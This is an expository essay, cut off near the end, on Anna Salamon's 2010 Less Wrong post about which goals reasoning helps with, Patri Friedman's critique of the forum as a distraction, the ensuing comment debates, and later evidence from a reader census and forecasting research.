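# Anna Salamon's "Goals for which Less Wrong does (and doesn't) help" (2010): the argument, the dispute and the later test

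## The 2010 charge that Less Wrong distracted its readers

"Goals for which Less Wrong does (and doesn't) help" is a short essay that Anna Salamon posted on 18 November 2010 on Less Wrong, a community blog about reasoning well. It responds to Patri Friedman, another member, who had argued on the site two months earlier that reading it did not help people reach their goals and probably made them worse at it, because they read for fun while believing they were training. An earlier post by Salamon had prompted his complaint, and both posts reflected a doubt almost as old as the forum.

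Less Wrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, began in 2006. Yudkowsky founded Less Wrong in 2009 and, according to the EA Forum's history of the site, stocked it with his earlier essays, in themed series that members call the Sequences. In *About Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky (2009) wrote that the site's purpose was to refine "the art of human rationality" and pointed to new experiments on how people misjudge evidence. Members with enough points could publish, readers voted posts and comments up or down, and editors promoted the best posts to the front page. Friedman later based much of the case against Less Wrong on this format, a stream of new posts with a running score.

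Salamon was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small group whose staff expected machines to surpass human intelligence and feared the result. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) described her as a former NASA researcher and reported that she warned the institute's conference that people and a much more intelligent machine with different goals may compete for resources, and that the people will lose. Many people were involved in both the institute and Less Wrong. Karnofsky (2011), in interview notes for the charity evaluator GiveWell, listed four full-time employees of the institute, including Salamon and Yudkowsky. Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, wrote that fifteen Less Wrong readers had spent the previous summer in a house in Santa Clara, working on projects to reduce existential risk,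 the risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's future. She later helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning in workshops.

Less Wrong members used the word "rationality" in two senses. In *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, Yudkowsky (2009) defined epistemic rationality as systematically making one's beliefs more accurate, and instrumental rationality as systematically achieving one's values. Someone who goes to get a book from a bookcase they believe is there, and finds a bare wall, has failed at epistemic rationality. Someone who types with two fingers for hours every day and never tries a typing course fails at instrumental rationality, though they may not believe anything false. Yudkowsky took probability theory as the standard for belief and decision theory as the standard for action. He added that nobody can carry out the full calculations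 on real problems, so people also need the skills to learn their own flaws and to get into an emotional state in which they can face the truth and act on it.

### Alexander's doubt

Within a month, Scott Alexander, one of the forum's regular writers, questioned the practical value of that craft. Alexander (2009), in *Extreme Rationality*, granted that a fool gains a great deal by becoming a sensible, scientifically literate person. He called what the forum's own techniques add to that "x-rationality" and asked what benefits it brought. He counted benefits such as money, status, popularity and scientific discovery, but not clearer thinking for its own sake, though he said he had gained plenty of it.

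Part of his evidence was a thread in which another member, Vladimir Nesov, had asked readers to list what x-rationality had done for their lives. Only a handful answered, and most listed nothing very practical. Salamon, who had an impressive list, was surprised to see so few gains, since placebo effects and coincidence alone should have produced some, such as cured headaches. Alexander added that people who have put a lot of time into a technique have a strong motive to convince themselves that it worked. The short list is therefore stronger evidence against practical benefits than it first appears, although it includes only readers who chose to reply.

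Alexander's main explanation for why better reasoning would not bring better results was akrasia, the forum's word for failing to do what one has decided to do. He compared willpower to a limiting reagent in chemistry, which stops a reaction when it runs out, however much of the other ingredients is left. He admitted that akrasia could not explain everything, because someone able to pick winning stocks would need only enough willpower to phone a broker. But he thought most people already reason well enough about their own business and save their wild ideas for politics and religion. Much of this competence does not involve explicit reasoning. A good pool player does not solve the equations of motion, and a calculus course would not improve the player's shots. Success also depends on height, hairstyle, social skills and many other things, so the effect of any one of them is hard to isolate.

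Alexander guessed that x-rationality and success correlate at about 0.1, perhaps 0.2 in a few businesses such as finance. Squaring those correlations gives the share of variation in success associated with x-rationality, which is about 1%, or 4% in those businesses. The guess was not based on data, but Alexander proposed a test that readers could run on themselves. For a week or a month, they would mark every conscious decision and note whether the forum's techniques had a serious chance of changing it (he suggested one in three) and whether they then acted on the conclusion. When he tried this for a few days, he found practically no decisions that the techniques had a serious chance of changing, and he did not reliably follow the conclusions he reached. He acknowledged that the test was terribly controlled.

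One commenter answered with a list of common mistakes that an art of rationality ought to fix. For example, people train for years for a job "to make more money" and never look up what it pays, or try to persuade others by explaining what they themselves want. Another commenter thought a reminder would fix these mistakes as well as the art would, and asked who would do better on those points, someone who had read the whole archive except the first commenter's list or someone who had read only the list.

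### Salamon's list

Salamon was interested in the same kind of mistake. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that she said at the 2009 summit that people act from roles rather than goals, and that they go through medical school because they value the role of doctor, without doing basic research on salaries. The magazine's correspondent wondered drily whether she gave conference talks purely to maximize her income. That joke does not apply to the version she wrote in September 2010, which covers only people who say they are training to make money.

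Salamon (2010), in *Humans are not automatically strategic*, took up another member's question of why someone who wants to be the best comedian ever would prepare by watching reruns of a cartoon. She compared this to an eight-year-old failing a calculus test, where most possible answers are wrong and nothing steers the child to the right ones. Most ways of pursuing a goal are also poor, she argued, and neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard toward the few good ones, so she saw no need for a hidden motive such as fear of success. By default, people tell stories about their goals, choose activities that suit the role, and sometimes feel glad or disappointed at the outcome. Salamon listed eight things that they do not do by default. These include asking what they are trying to achieve and how they could tell if they had achieved it, and tracking their progress. They also include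 gathering relevant information, for instance by asking how others usually reach the same goal, and testing many methods, including unfamiliar ones, while recording which work.

Salamon guessed that perhaps five percent of people could see why the habits on the list would help once someone pointed it out. Even they would not adopt the habits automatically, she argued, because verbal reasoning has little influence on the motives that drive behavior. A visitor can know that the glass floor of a tall building is safe and still balk at walking on it. Walking across it often enough does change the reaction, so she thought people could train themselves, and she was keen to try. She remarked that this skill "hasn't been taught in much detail on LW" and closed by asking readers what had worked for them.

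### Friedman's reply

Few of the early comments answered her question, as Friedman pointed out. He wrote that members seemed to prefer debating biases to the dull trial and error of correcting them, and that an hour on a productivity writer's site would teach more instrumental rationality than Less Wrong did. By his account, this quickly became the top comment under the post. One member suggested that if the web had many good self-help sites but no good site about rationality itself, Less Wrong should keep to rationality. On 14 September, Friedman posted his case in full.

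Friedman (2010) argued in *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction* that reading Less Wrong gives people practice at being distracted. He defined "Work" as time in which people force their attention onto the tasks they have consciously judged most effective for their chosen goals, instead of letting it drift to whatever is shiny and fun. He thought that choosing the tasks is fairly easy once people make their goals explicit and keep checking whether their actions serve them, but that most people struggle to make themselves do the tasks. Because people generally get better at things by doing them, he reasoned, anyone who wants more control over their attention has to practice controlling it. In his view, Less Wrong instead offers a succession of short posts, which people mostly open when they want a distraction and which are entertaining to exactly those who wish to be more rational.

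Friedman thought the blog did more harm than wasting time, because readers counted that time as self-improvement. Someone who spends an evening reading posts about procrastination feels that some of the work is already done, and so is less likely to start it. He contrasted this with Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which he considered beneficial because its readers know they are reading for fun, it replaces less educational fun, and it teaches a little reasoning. On this argument, the harm comes from mistaking the reading for self-improvement, not from enjoying it. This is the strongest part of his case, and it holds even if he was wrong that growth has to feel like effort. But he did not show how many readers make the mistake, citing only himself and the friends he had polled. He deliberately kept the argument brief because he expected more from gathering people who already agreed and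 letting their results persuade the rest.

For the claim about effort, Friedman turned to research on how people acquire expertise. He took from it six features of "deliberate practice":

1. It is not enjoyable in itself.
2. It is neither play nor paid practice. (A band at a wedding plays what it already plays well.)
3. It bears on the skill that the learner wants.
4. It is more than watching somebody else perform.
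5. It demands the learner's effort and attention.
6. A coach or teacher often selects the exercises.

Reading the Sequences meets few of these conditions. It is pleasant, the reader mostly watches someone else reason, and nobody sets exercises or checks answers. Friedman's example of an activity that does meet them was meditation, which he described as a boring and difficult drill in directing one's attention and noticing where it has gone.

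Several commenters objected to the first feature. One said that nearly everyone who is really productive loves the work, like a monk who treats each moment of copying a manuscript as prayer. Friedman answered that working on what one likes is very different from telling oneself that one likes one's work. Another commenter pointed out that the usual advice is to remove temptations, not to build up willpower by resisting them. Friedman agreed that this was the better method and said that the temptation to remove would then be Less Wrong. The reply is a good one, but it gives the unpleasant exercises a smaller role. He had already conceded in a footnote that some ways to grow are fun, but he thought that there were few of them and that most people had already used them.

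Friedman wanted something more like a gym in place of the blog, and he borrowed Yudkowsky's phrase for it, "rationality dojo," after the halls where people train in martial arts. Local groups would meet in person to practice specific skills, and members would learn from the more skilled, compete with their equals and teach the less skilled. He could not say why meeting in person mattered, but everyone who had told him they got useful practice through Less Wrong had credited the local meetups. Paid teachers would run the groups. He thought it ludicrous to expect people writing posts in their spare time to devise better training than trained professionals would, and he expected members who valued the training to pay for it.

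Friedman also wanted to change the written material. Blog readers look at recent posts and authors never substantially revise old ones, so effort goes into writing that people soon stop seeing. He wanted people to accumulate and correct a large body of knowledge, beginning with a survey of the best existing self-help literature. Most entries would contain an exercise or idea that a reader could apply at once. His models were CrossFit, the fitness program, and the "pickup artist" community, in which men coach one another in attracting women. Both had spread quickly, and pickup workshops sent students out to practice. He argued that the skill communities that last are the ones that work. That inference is weak because a movement can also last by being good at recruiting, as he partly admitted in a footnote.

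In an update at the head of the post, Friedman conceded that people could read Less Wrong in their leisure time instead of a newspaper, and that it exposed them to important ideas they might not meet elsewhere. He denied only that reading fun things on the internet makes people better at achieving their goals. He thought those who came to learn about biases or existential risk, rather than to become more rational, probably gained from the site, but he warned them that many opiate addictions start with a legitimate painkiller.

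Friedman also thought the forum's philosophy, and its contributions to epistemic rationality, useful in small, occasional doses for working out what one's goals are. He wrote that people should re-examine their goals about once a year and at the major forks in life, and that a regularly updated blog was "way overkill" for that purpose. In a footnote, he added that understanding existential risks is certainly not easy, and that it is important for setting the portion of one's goals that has to do with helping the world, but that this is a minor part of most people's goals, which concern their own lives. He may well have been right about most people, but helping the world was a full-time job for Salamon and her colleagues. He advised them to train people first in reaching their own goals, which people have every incentive to learn, and then to bring the public causes to the larger audience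 this would create.

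## Salamon's argument: reasoning matters most where results cannot be tested

Shortly before Salamon wrote *Goals for which Less Wrong does (and doesn't) help* (2010), her reply to Friedman, she talked with a man she called Jim, who was looking for a career in which he could "help shape the singularity (or simply the future of humanity)" for the better. On the forum, "the singularity" meant the expected transformation of the world by machines more intelligent than people. Salamon described Jim as thoughtful, capable and careful to have goals rather than roles. After reading Friedman's post, which he said had "hit him like a load of bricks," he had set up a program to block Less Wrong and all his other blogs. Salamon thought Friedman had made useful points. But Jim's ideas about how to help the world seemed to her to contain several errors of a kind that the forum could have helped with, and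 she saw nothing in his focused, offline life that would correct them.

### Goals with and without feedback

Salamon's argument starts from feedback, meaning results that show whether an attempt worked. Where feedback is plentiful and easy to get, she wrote, "you hardly need reasoning." A person who wants to sculpt should find some clay and a hands-on course, try many methods, copy the best sculptors and notice what works. She thought the same of small talk, cooking, selling and programming. She called reading Less Wrong a bad way to learn such skills, so she and Friedman agreed about these.

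For other goals, people cannot get this kind of feedback. Salamon's first example was cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Nobody can try both buying it and not buying it to see which works better, because anyone who chooses wrongly the first time cannot choose again. People also cannot use trial and error to find out which ethical views to hold, what long-term outcomes for humanity are likely, how to help the distant poor, or which retirement investments will stay safe for the next forty years.

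Salamon argued that people have to reason about such questions, although human reasoning often fails. If the question is tricky enough, they also have to get better at reasoning, which means developing epistemic rationality. She advised them to spend time with the best reasoners they could find, which she thought would mean Less Wrong for many readers. She recommended that they read the Sequences and post their own thinking so that others could find the mistakes. She did not suggest reading every comment, since a textbook or an exercise would be a better use of the time. But she held that people can improve their epistemic rationality, unlike their sculpting, by sitting and reading, even when the reading is fun.

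The words "tricky enough" matter to the argument. People who lack feedback have a reason to think before acting, but they have a reason to train their thinking only if it is likely to go wrong without training. For example, a person can decide against putting a pension into lottery tickets without having read the Sequences.

Salamon also rejected two common ways of avoiding these questions. Some people call such subjects unscientific and hold that respectable people should not discuss them. But people still have to choose even if they don't discuss the subject. Someone with savings has to put them somewhere, and someone who never forms a view on cryonics will die without having bought it. Other people switch to a similar question that is easier to answer with data. For example, they want to know how much good a charity does, but they rate it by how little it spends on overhead, such as administration.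 A charity with 5% overhead could still spend the other 95% of its budget on a program that helps nobody.

Psychologists have described an automatic version of the same switch. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein studied the skilled intuition of experts such as firefighters. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they gave the example of Julie, a graduating student who could read fluently at age four. Most people asked to guess her college grades immediately think of an average as impressive as her early reading, although early reading does not predict grades that well.

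### Jim's plan

Jim was considering a career of "raising awareness" about the virtues of the free market. As Salamon reconstructed the plan, it would improve humanity's future only if four things happened:

1. The campaign made Americans more enthusiastic about free markets.
2. That enthusiasm increased the use of free markets in poor countries.
3. Freer markets made people in those countries better off and better educated.
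4. Having more people able to think about humanity's future made that future better.

Suppose each of these four has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, which is a natural way to estimate the links of a chain. The chance of all four is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If 80% is instead the overall chance of each link, the answer depends on how the links are related. It is still about 41% if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 20%, if no two would ever fail together, to 80%, if they would all fail together.

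In a comment on Salamon's post, shokwave counted eight links in the plan, which at 80% each gives at most about 17%, and thought some links deserved less than 80%. The commenter added that people tend to average such figures instead of multiplying them, so the plan would feel to Jim as if it had an 80% chance. The warning is sound, but the drop from 41% to 17% depends on how finely the plan is divided. If an 80% link is split into two equally likely steps, each should get about 89%, because 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. Keeping 80% for every step makes any plan look less likely to succeed when it is described in more detail.

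Another commenter, billswift, objected to Salamon's remark that "conjunctions are unlikely." A conjunction is a claim that several things are all true, and it can never be more likely than any one of its parts. It can still be much more likely than a rival plan with fewer parts. Billswift had seen people learn about this error and then overcorrect by lowering their estimate of every conjunction they met.

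The objection is correct, and the comparison also depends on how much good each plan would do. A plan with a 17% chance of doing ten units of good has an expected value of 1.7 units, while a plan with an 80% chance of doing one unit has an expected value of 0.8. Jim's plan could also succeed in part. If every step but the last worked, people in poor countries would still be richer and better educated. Jim needed a list of other things he could do with the same years, with a rough probability and payoff for each.

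Salamon did make some of that comparison. She thought the plan was not the most direct way to reach Jim's stated goal. Someone who paid for schools in a poor country, for example, would still need the last link but not the first two. She also cited general arguments that donating is often better than working directly in a field, and that some kinds of philanthropy are many orders of magnitude more effective than others. If she was right about philanthropy, that point matters far more than multiplying the probabilities correctly. Mistaking a 17% chance for an 80% chance inflates a plan's value by a factor of less than five, whereas choosing the wrong cause could reduce it by a factor of a hundred or more. She therefore advised considerable research before giving, and granted that Jim's email to her was research of that kind.

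He seemed smart and well-meaning to Salamon. She thought Less Wrong would help him mainly because he was "more verbally jumbled" than she would have expected of someone who had spent longer around the forum, and worse at breaking a complex question into parts he could examine separately.

### Partial and misleading feedback

JGWeissman, a commenter and evidently a programmer, doubted that programming belonged among the tasks that need little reasoning. Programmers see at once whether a program runs, but they may wait years to find out whether others can maintain it, how it performs on large problems or how an intruder could abuse it. Even the quick feedback takes some abstract thought, because the programmer has to decide which unusual cases to test. A programmer who never tries the program on an empty file, for example, will not learn that it crashes on one. Salamon had written as if the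 world simply provides feedback.

Research on expertise supports JGWeissman. Kahneman and Klein reported that auditors may be expert with hard data, such as unpaid customer accounts, but much less so at spotting signs of fraud, and that weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. They called this "fractionated expertise" and considered it the rule in professional life. Salamon's criterion therefore works better for single questions than for whole occupations. This also applies to the goals for which she thought trial and error was unavailable. For example, a donor cannot see what a gift did abroad, but a charity can sometimes compare villages that received its program with similar villages that did not.

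The psychologist Robin Hogarth drew a distinction close to Salamon's in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002). He called a learning environment "kind" if people receive accurate and timely feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or misleading. "You cannot learn from feedback you do not receive," he wrote, which is Salamon's point about cryonics. Her argument does not address misleading feedback, which can make her advice to try things and notice what works harmful.

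Hogarth's best-known example is a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were clear, by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions always came true, which gave him plenty of feedback confirming his method, but he was giving patients typhoid himself because he did not wash his hands between examinations.

Less dramatic cases are common. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, proposed comparing the situation in which people learn something with the one in which they use it. They imagined a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores. The manager can't tell how good the test is without knowing how the others would have done. Selling, which Salamon thought needed little reasoning, can go wrong in a similar way if a salesperson counts sales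 but never hears from customers who regretted buying.

The same comparison applies to a dispute about retirement savings in the comments on Salamon's post. A commenter, XiXiDu, suggested that people could ask their parents or grandparents about investments, and thought this very different from predicting what self-improving machines would do. Salamon replied that many Americans had trusted real estate because it had been safe for generations, "and then it wasn't." In the terms of Hogarth and colleagues, the grandparents had learned from years that did not include the kind of fall in house prices their grandchildren would face.

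Salamon agreed that it was harder to think sensibly about the impact of artificial intelligence than to judge mortgage-backed securities, but called this a difference of degree. She thought studying rationality helped with both, and pointed out that many people in finance study probability and common errors of judgment. The example gives her claim little support, because banks that employed such people had bought the securities.

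People can sometimes create the feedback they lack. Hogarth and colleagues recommended building kind environments, for instance with simulations that show people the outcomes of a chance process one after another. In earlier experiments, participants who used such simulations gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. A saver could simulate how often a given portfolio runs out before they turn ninety. The result would only be as accurate as the assumptions about future returns, and nobody has the data to build a useful simulation for cryonics.

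Salamon's argument has a more serious difficulty. Kahneman and Klein said that people need two conditions to develop skilled intuition: an environment with reliable cues to what will happen, and the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. A lack of feedback violates only the second condition. But some environments have hardly any cues to learn, and Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts and the future prices of individual stocks in this group. They cited a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. They explained that the task is impossible. If it is also impossible to predict "what long-term human outcomes are likely," better reasoning will not supply the answer.

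It might still help people decide what to do. An investor who accepts that nobody can predict individual stocks has a good reason to spread the money over many of them. Explicit methods can also outperform intuition when the cues are weak but real. Kahneman and Klein described a review of 136 studies, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgments with simple formulas or other mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with no difference in 65. But building such a rule requires a large set of similar cases with known outcomes, which Jim did not have.

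Without a formula, Jim had to rely on his own deliberate reasoning, which Hogarth expected to produce more errors as a problem grows more complex. Those errors can be large, as when a checkout clerk in Hogarth's example misplaces a decimal point and announces a grocery bill of $2,376.53. The shopper expected to pay about $100 and immediately knows that something is wrong, but Jim had no similar expectation to check his conclusions against. Salamon's argument gives people with goals like Jim's a reason to want better reasoning, but it does not establish how much better reasoning would help them.

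### How hard it is to choose what to do

Salamon and Friedman disagreed mainly about how hard it is to choose one's tasks. In *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction*, Friedman called this "pretty easy" for people who have explicit goals and keep checking whether their actions serve those goals.

Friedman's method depends on feedback. Someone who wants to run faster can check a stopwatch every week and change the training if the times do not improve. Jim could not check whether a campaign for free markets had improved the future of humanity. He could count his audience, but audience size is about as useful for judging the campaign as overhead is for judging a charity. Friedman's advice therefore works for the goals that Salamon thought needed little reasoning, but gives hardly any guidance on the others. Those include more than helping the world, which Friedman had set aside as a minor goal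 for most people. Salamon's examples also included saving for retirement, which matters to people who have no plans to help anyone else.

Jim was Salamon's counterexample. He had an explicit goal and had taken control of his attention by blocking his blogs, much as Friedman wanted, but he was still considering a plan she thought weak.

If Salamon judged the plan correctly, the case shows that a focused person with a clear goal can choose tasks badly. It does not show how often this happens, and Friedman's claim was about people in general. Readers also have only Salamon's account of the conversation. Nobody had seen the plan's results, so she had to judge it by reasoning alone, as her own argument implies. She was not neutral, since she worked for a nonprofit concerned with the singularity and one of her objections was that Jim might do more good by donating. The case also does not show that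 Less Wrong would have corrected Jim's errors, since he made them despite having evidently read the forum enough to want to block it.

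## Does reading Less Wrong improve reasoning, and how could an outsider tell?

Salamon's advice to people like Jim depends on a second claim, that they can make their beliefs more accurate by reading the Sequences, talking with careful reasoners and letting others find their mistakes. She offered little evidence for this in *Goals for which Less Wrong does (and doesn’t) help* beyond saying that the Sequences had "helped many of us quite a bit." In the comments, she argued the point at greater length with XiXiDu, the commenter who had suggested asking one's grandparents about investments.

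### XiXiDu's doubts

XiXiDu, who had no formal education and had gone beyond basic arithmetic only in the past year, called Less Wrong one of his favorite places online, but he could not tell outsiders why they should trust it. People he tried to introduce to the site skimmed a few posts and found nothing new. He did think its work on decision theory and its warnings about advanced AI were new. But newcomers could not judge either without long study, so they had to take the members' word that the members reasoned well.

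XiXiDu also thought the forum failed to reach the people who needed it, because they lacked the education to follow the posts, while those who could follow them already knew most of what they contained. He had given up on a recent post about statistics at the words "within-cluster sum of squared differences." One commenter replied that a reader need only know what a difference is and what squaring is. The post's author agreed with XiXiDu that calculating this seems normal only to someone who has learned that it measures how spread out the data are.

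Checking the forum's claims would also be difficult. XiXiDu took the forum's main conclusions to be that people should buy cryonics and give money to research on safe AI. Someone without schooling who wanted to verify these conclusions first would have to study for years, and would earn too little during that time to act on them. He thought most people should rely on data and expert judgment, and leave the forum's kind of abstract prediction to the most intelligent and educated.

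Salamon answered that she had called Less Wrong only the best community of people trying to reason well that many readers could easily reach. She had not claimed that its members were the best reasoners anywhere, and she did not ask anyone to accept its conclusions. She said readers could learn to decide for themselves which claims were likely to be true. In her experience, a fairly small amount of reading and practice, compatible with earning a living, helped many people significantly.

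The narrower claim, that the reasoning on Less Wrong is better than the nearby alternatives, is easier to defend but gives less support to Salamon's advice. The best piano teacher in a small town may still be too bad to improve anyone's playing. A newcomer needs to know whether the reasoning on Less Wrong is good, and the comparison is little help with that.

### Judging habits instead of conclusions

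Salamon conceded that outsiders cannot easily assess people by their opinions on a few controversial questions, because they would have to know the right answers already. Members of a community also copy one another, so a hundred people who agree about cryonics may provide little more evidence than one. She suggested looking at how people think instead. She wrote that Less Wrong members say they aim for true beliefs and do not pride themselves on faith or optimism. She thought they were better than average at showing curiosity, changing their claims in response to evidence, looking for evidence against their views and splitting a complicated claim into parts. She had known much of this in some sense before she read the Sequences, but reading them had made it a habit.

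This helps an outsider somewhat. Someone who knows nothing about AI can still see whether a writer answers the objection somebody actually made. But the outsider also needs a reason to believe that people with these habits end up with truer beliefs, and nobody can check that on questions whose answers are still unknown. People can also learn to display a habit. On a forum whose members admire changing one's mind, announcing a change of mind may win approval whether or not the new belief is better.

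Habits are also hard to judge from a few comments, as Salamon found in the same thread. She told XiXiDu that he did not appear curious and was not separating his claims. Another commenter thought he was curious but had trouble expressing himself, and noted that he had compiled a popular list of resources for the forum. Salamon agreed and took back the remark about curiosity. XiXiDu then explained that he did not really disagree with anything on Less Wrong and had been voicing outsiders' objections to see how members would answer them. Salamon had misjudged one of the habits she wanted newcomers to look for, but she showed another by correcting herself as soon as she saw the evidence.

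One commenter offered XiXiDu a simpler test, which was to discuss a moderately difficult question with someone and notice whether you come away less confused. The commenter admitted that this measures how well the person communicates with you. A listener who does not know the subject may also feel less confused after hearing a clear explanation that is wrong.

Andrew Critch, another member, defended the forum more confidently the next day in *Yes, a blog* (Critch, 2010). People he recommended it to would ask whether he really thought the best existing philosophical treatise on rationality was a blog, and he answered that at the moment he did. He compared society to a sieve that keeps good ideas and loses some bad ones, so nobody has to read Hume to learn about empiricism. He thought Less Wrong sped up this filtering because readers vote on posts and because the Sequences gave them a shared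 vocabulary from science and mathematics for disagreeing productively.

Critch admitted that some bad ideas survive because they spread well. Voting does not solve this, since voters can only select what seems right to them. A commenter whom others addressed as Taw objected that nearly every group in history has considered itself the best or among the best, always with anecdotes to prove it, and asked for hard evidence. Someone replied that claiming to be best at the one activity a group concentrates on is much more modest. That is true, and chess clubs do contain unusually good players. But people who vote on essays about reasoning have no test of their skill comparable to losing a chess game.

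The month before her reply to Friedman, Salamon warned in *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* (2010) that explicit reasoning is "often nuts" and can make people's actions worse. One of her examples was Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who murdered people because of a theory about technology. She thought his beliefs were crazy only in an ordinary way and that he was unusual in acting on them. Most people are safer because they act from habit and copy others, and make up their reasons afterward. She also described friends whose strictness about literal honesty led them to turn down jobs that required a loyalty oath.

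Salamon recommended making reasoning safer by checking which methods of prediction have worked in the past, approaching a question from several independent directions, and building safeguards into plans in case the theory is wrong. She told people whose beliefs swing with the last book they read to give no extra weight to the argument in front of them. She also suggested paying attention to gut expectations, such as the sinking feeling a Communist might notice while touring Stalin's Russia. The user cousin_it thought her examples showed the danger of ideals, not of reasoning, and said that people who reason for personal gain hardly need such precautions because they can drop any crazy habit that does not help them. But people can do this only when they can see that a habit is failing. Someone trying to improve the distant future cannot, so Salamon's precautions matter most for the goals she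 wanted Less Wrong to help with. Readers who become more willing to act on arguments without getting better at judging them could end up worse off.

### What readers said they had gained

Some commenters answered XiXiDu from their own experience. One of them, who wrote the statistics post and has since deleted their account, listed several benefits. An essay in the Sequences had settled their break with religion. They had found an intuitive explanation of quantum physics, learned that sensible people thought about cryonics and the singularity, and made a few friends. They also spent free time on Less Wrong that they used to spend on two worse forums. They now caught themselves asking, "do I think that's really plausible or am I just saying it?"

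That last habit is the only item on the list that directly concerns the skill Salamon had in mind, but the same user was not certain that Less Wrong helped people reach conclusions more rationally. They were also not sure that anyone could decide rationally when evidence is sparse and trial and error is impossible, the kind of case for which Salamon recommended the forum.

Another commenter claimed to be "quantifiably smarter" from time spent on Less Wrong but gave no measurement. As an example, the commenter argued that Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction could not have been the real reason many people supported the invasion, as they had claimed, because they went on supporting it after learning that the weapons did not exist. The commenter thought this would have taken a week to work out four years earlier. A reply pointed out that if such weapons would justify a war, the original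 decision should be judged by whether the leaders honestly and reasonably believed in them, which the later discovery does not settle. The commenter's confidence was therefore poor evidence of better reasoning, but the reply is a small example of the correction that Salamon said people could get by posting their thoughts.

Craig_Heldreth, Nisan and others discussed what kind of reading helps. Craig_Heldreth distinguished being smarter from appearing or feeling smarter, and suspected that many people pursue the last two while pretending to pursue the first. Craig_Heldreth thought that carefully working through Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*, or Landau and Lifshitz's ten-volume physics course, would achieve all three. One commenter doubted that reading about solved problems in programming or physics would improve someone's rationality faster than a blog devoted to the subject.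 The response was that "carefully working through" such a book mostly means solving problems. A further comment was that academics who say they have read a textbook usually mean that they took notes and did most of the exercises.

The exercises matter because a student who gets a physics problem wrong can usually find out, whereas a reader who agrees with an essay about overconfidence may remain just as overconfident. But physics problems may not teach anyone to judge charities, so the comparison doesn't show how much either the student or the reader would improve at the questions Salamon cared about.

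### Talking about rationality and succeeding

Luke Muehlhauser returned to the dispute between Friedman and Salamon in *Explicit and tacit rationality* (2013), where he compared three ways to spend a year: studying and discussing the Sequences, attending a workshop and practicing its techniques every week, or running a small business. He expected the first to teach people to talk intelligently about rationality and to protect them from some common philosophical mistakes, but he expected the other two to do more for their success. His example of someone who succeeds without talking about rationality in this way was Oprah Winfrey. She partly credits "the energy of the universe", but he argued that she must have made thousands of fairly good decisions on her way from poverty to a fortune.

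Commenters objected that this was circular. If people count as rational because they succeed, their success can't be evidence that rationality works. Success can also come from luck, so someone who gets rich by keeping nearly everything in one volatile asset has not thereby shown good judgment. The commenter gwern described a Less Wrong member who held more than 500 bitcoins, worth about $120,000, and had perhaps $1,000 to $10,000 in other assets. He asked readers to vote on whether the member should sell, and on how people would later regard the decision if the price collapsed or rose tenfold.

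Judging people by results fails for a different reason than judging them by habits. A single good result can be luck, and for Salamon's questions there may be no result to check. Muehlhauser thought that explicit reasoning could at least help people see that they should build quick feedback into whatever they want to succeed at. A commenter added that it could also help them choose which field to enter, which was the decision Jim faced.

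### The 2013 census

In *Practical Benefits of Rationality (LW Census Results)*, Dan of the Center for Applied Rationality, who posted as Unnamed (2014), analyzed two questions about practical benefits that Less Wrong had asked in its annual reader survey. The first asked how much respondents had benefited from the community, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average of about 1,450 answers was 1.4, and 15% chose the top answer, that their lives were much better than they would otherwise have been.

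People who met other members in person were the most enthusiastic. Among those who spent time with other members "all the time," 50% gave the top answer, as did 44% of those who had attended a full workshop and 35% of those who went to meetups regularly. The figure was 25% among respondents with the most background on the website, as measured by a combination of reading the Sequences, points, type of use and years in the community. It was highest, at 61%, among the 54 people who had found a romantic partner through Less Wrong, but finding a partner, though a real benefit, is not obviously a result of better reasoning.

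The second question, meant to get around this problem, was how often respondents found a new technique that helped them form accurate beliefs, get more done, be happier or improve their relationships. On average, they found one every 146 days. People who had no in-person contact with other members found one every 165 days, and the 39 who had both attended a workshop and constantly saw other members found one every 45 days. After Dan adjusted for the other variables, people who spent more time on the site each day found techniques slightly more often, but people with more background on it found them less often, about every 174 days.

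The differences came from how many techniques people tried. Respondents heard of a new one about every 12 days and tried one about every 55 days, and roughly a third of those they tried were worth keeping. No kind of involvement predicted a higher share of successes. If long experience of Less Wrong made people better at judging which advice would work for them, their share might have been higher. Veterans may have had fewer techniques left to discover, so their slower rate does not show that the Sequences harmed them.

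These results fit Friedman's preference for groups that meet in person, but they are correlations between self-reports. Dan noted that people who already like trying new things may be more likely to attend workshops. He also worked for the organization that ran the workshops. Vaniver, a commenter, pointed out that someone who thought Less Wrong had made their life worse would probably have left before the survey. Neither question tested whether anyone's beliefs were accurate, so the census bears more on Friedman's complaint than on Salamon's claim.

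### Training people to forecast

The best evidence that people can learn to form more accurate beliefs comes from forecasting tournaments, in which participants assign probabilities to events and researchers later compare these with what happened. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the Good Judgment Project, a team in a contest sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Participants forecast 199 geopolitical outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

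In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to different conditions. Some received no training, and others took a course of about 45 minutes in probability or in imagining scenarios. The probability course taught forecasters to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for errors such as overconfidence. Some forecasters worked alone, and others in online teams whose members could criticize one another's reasons.

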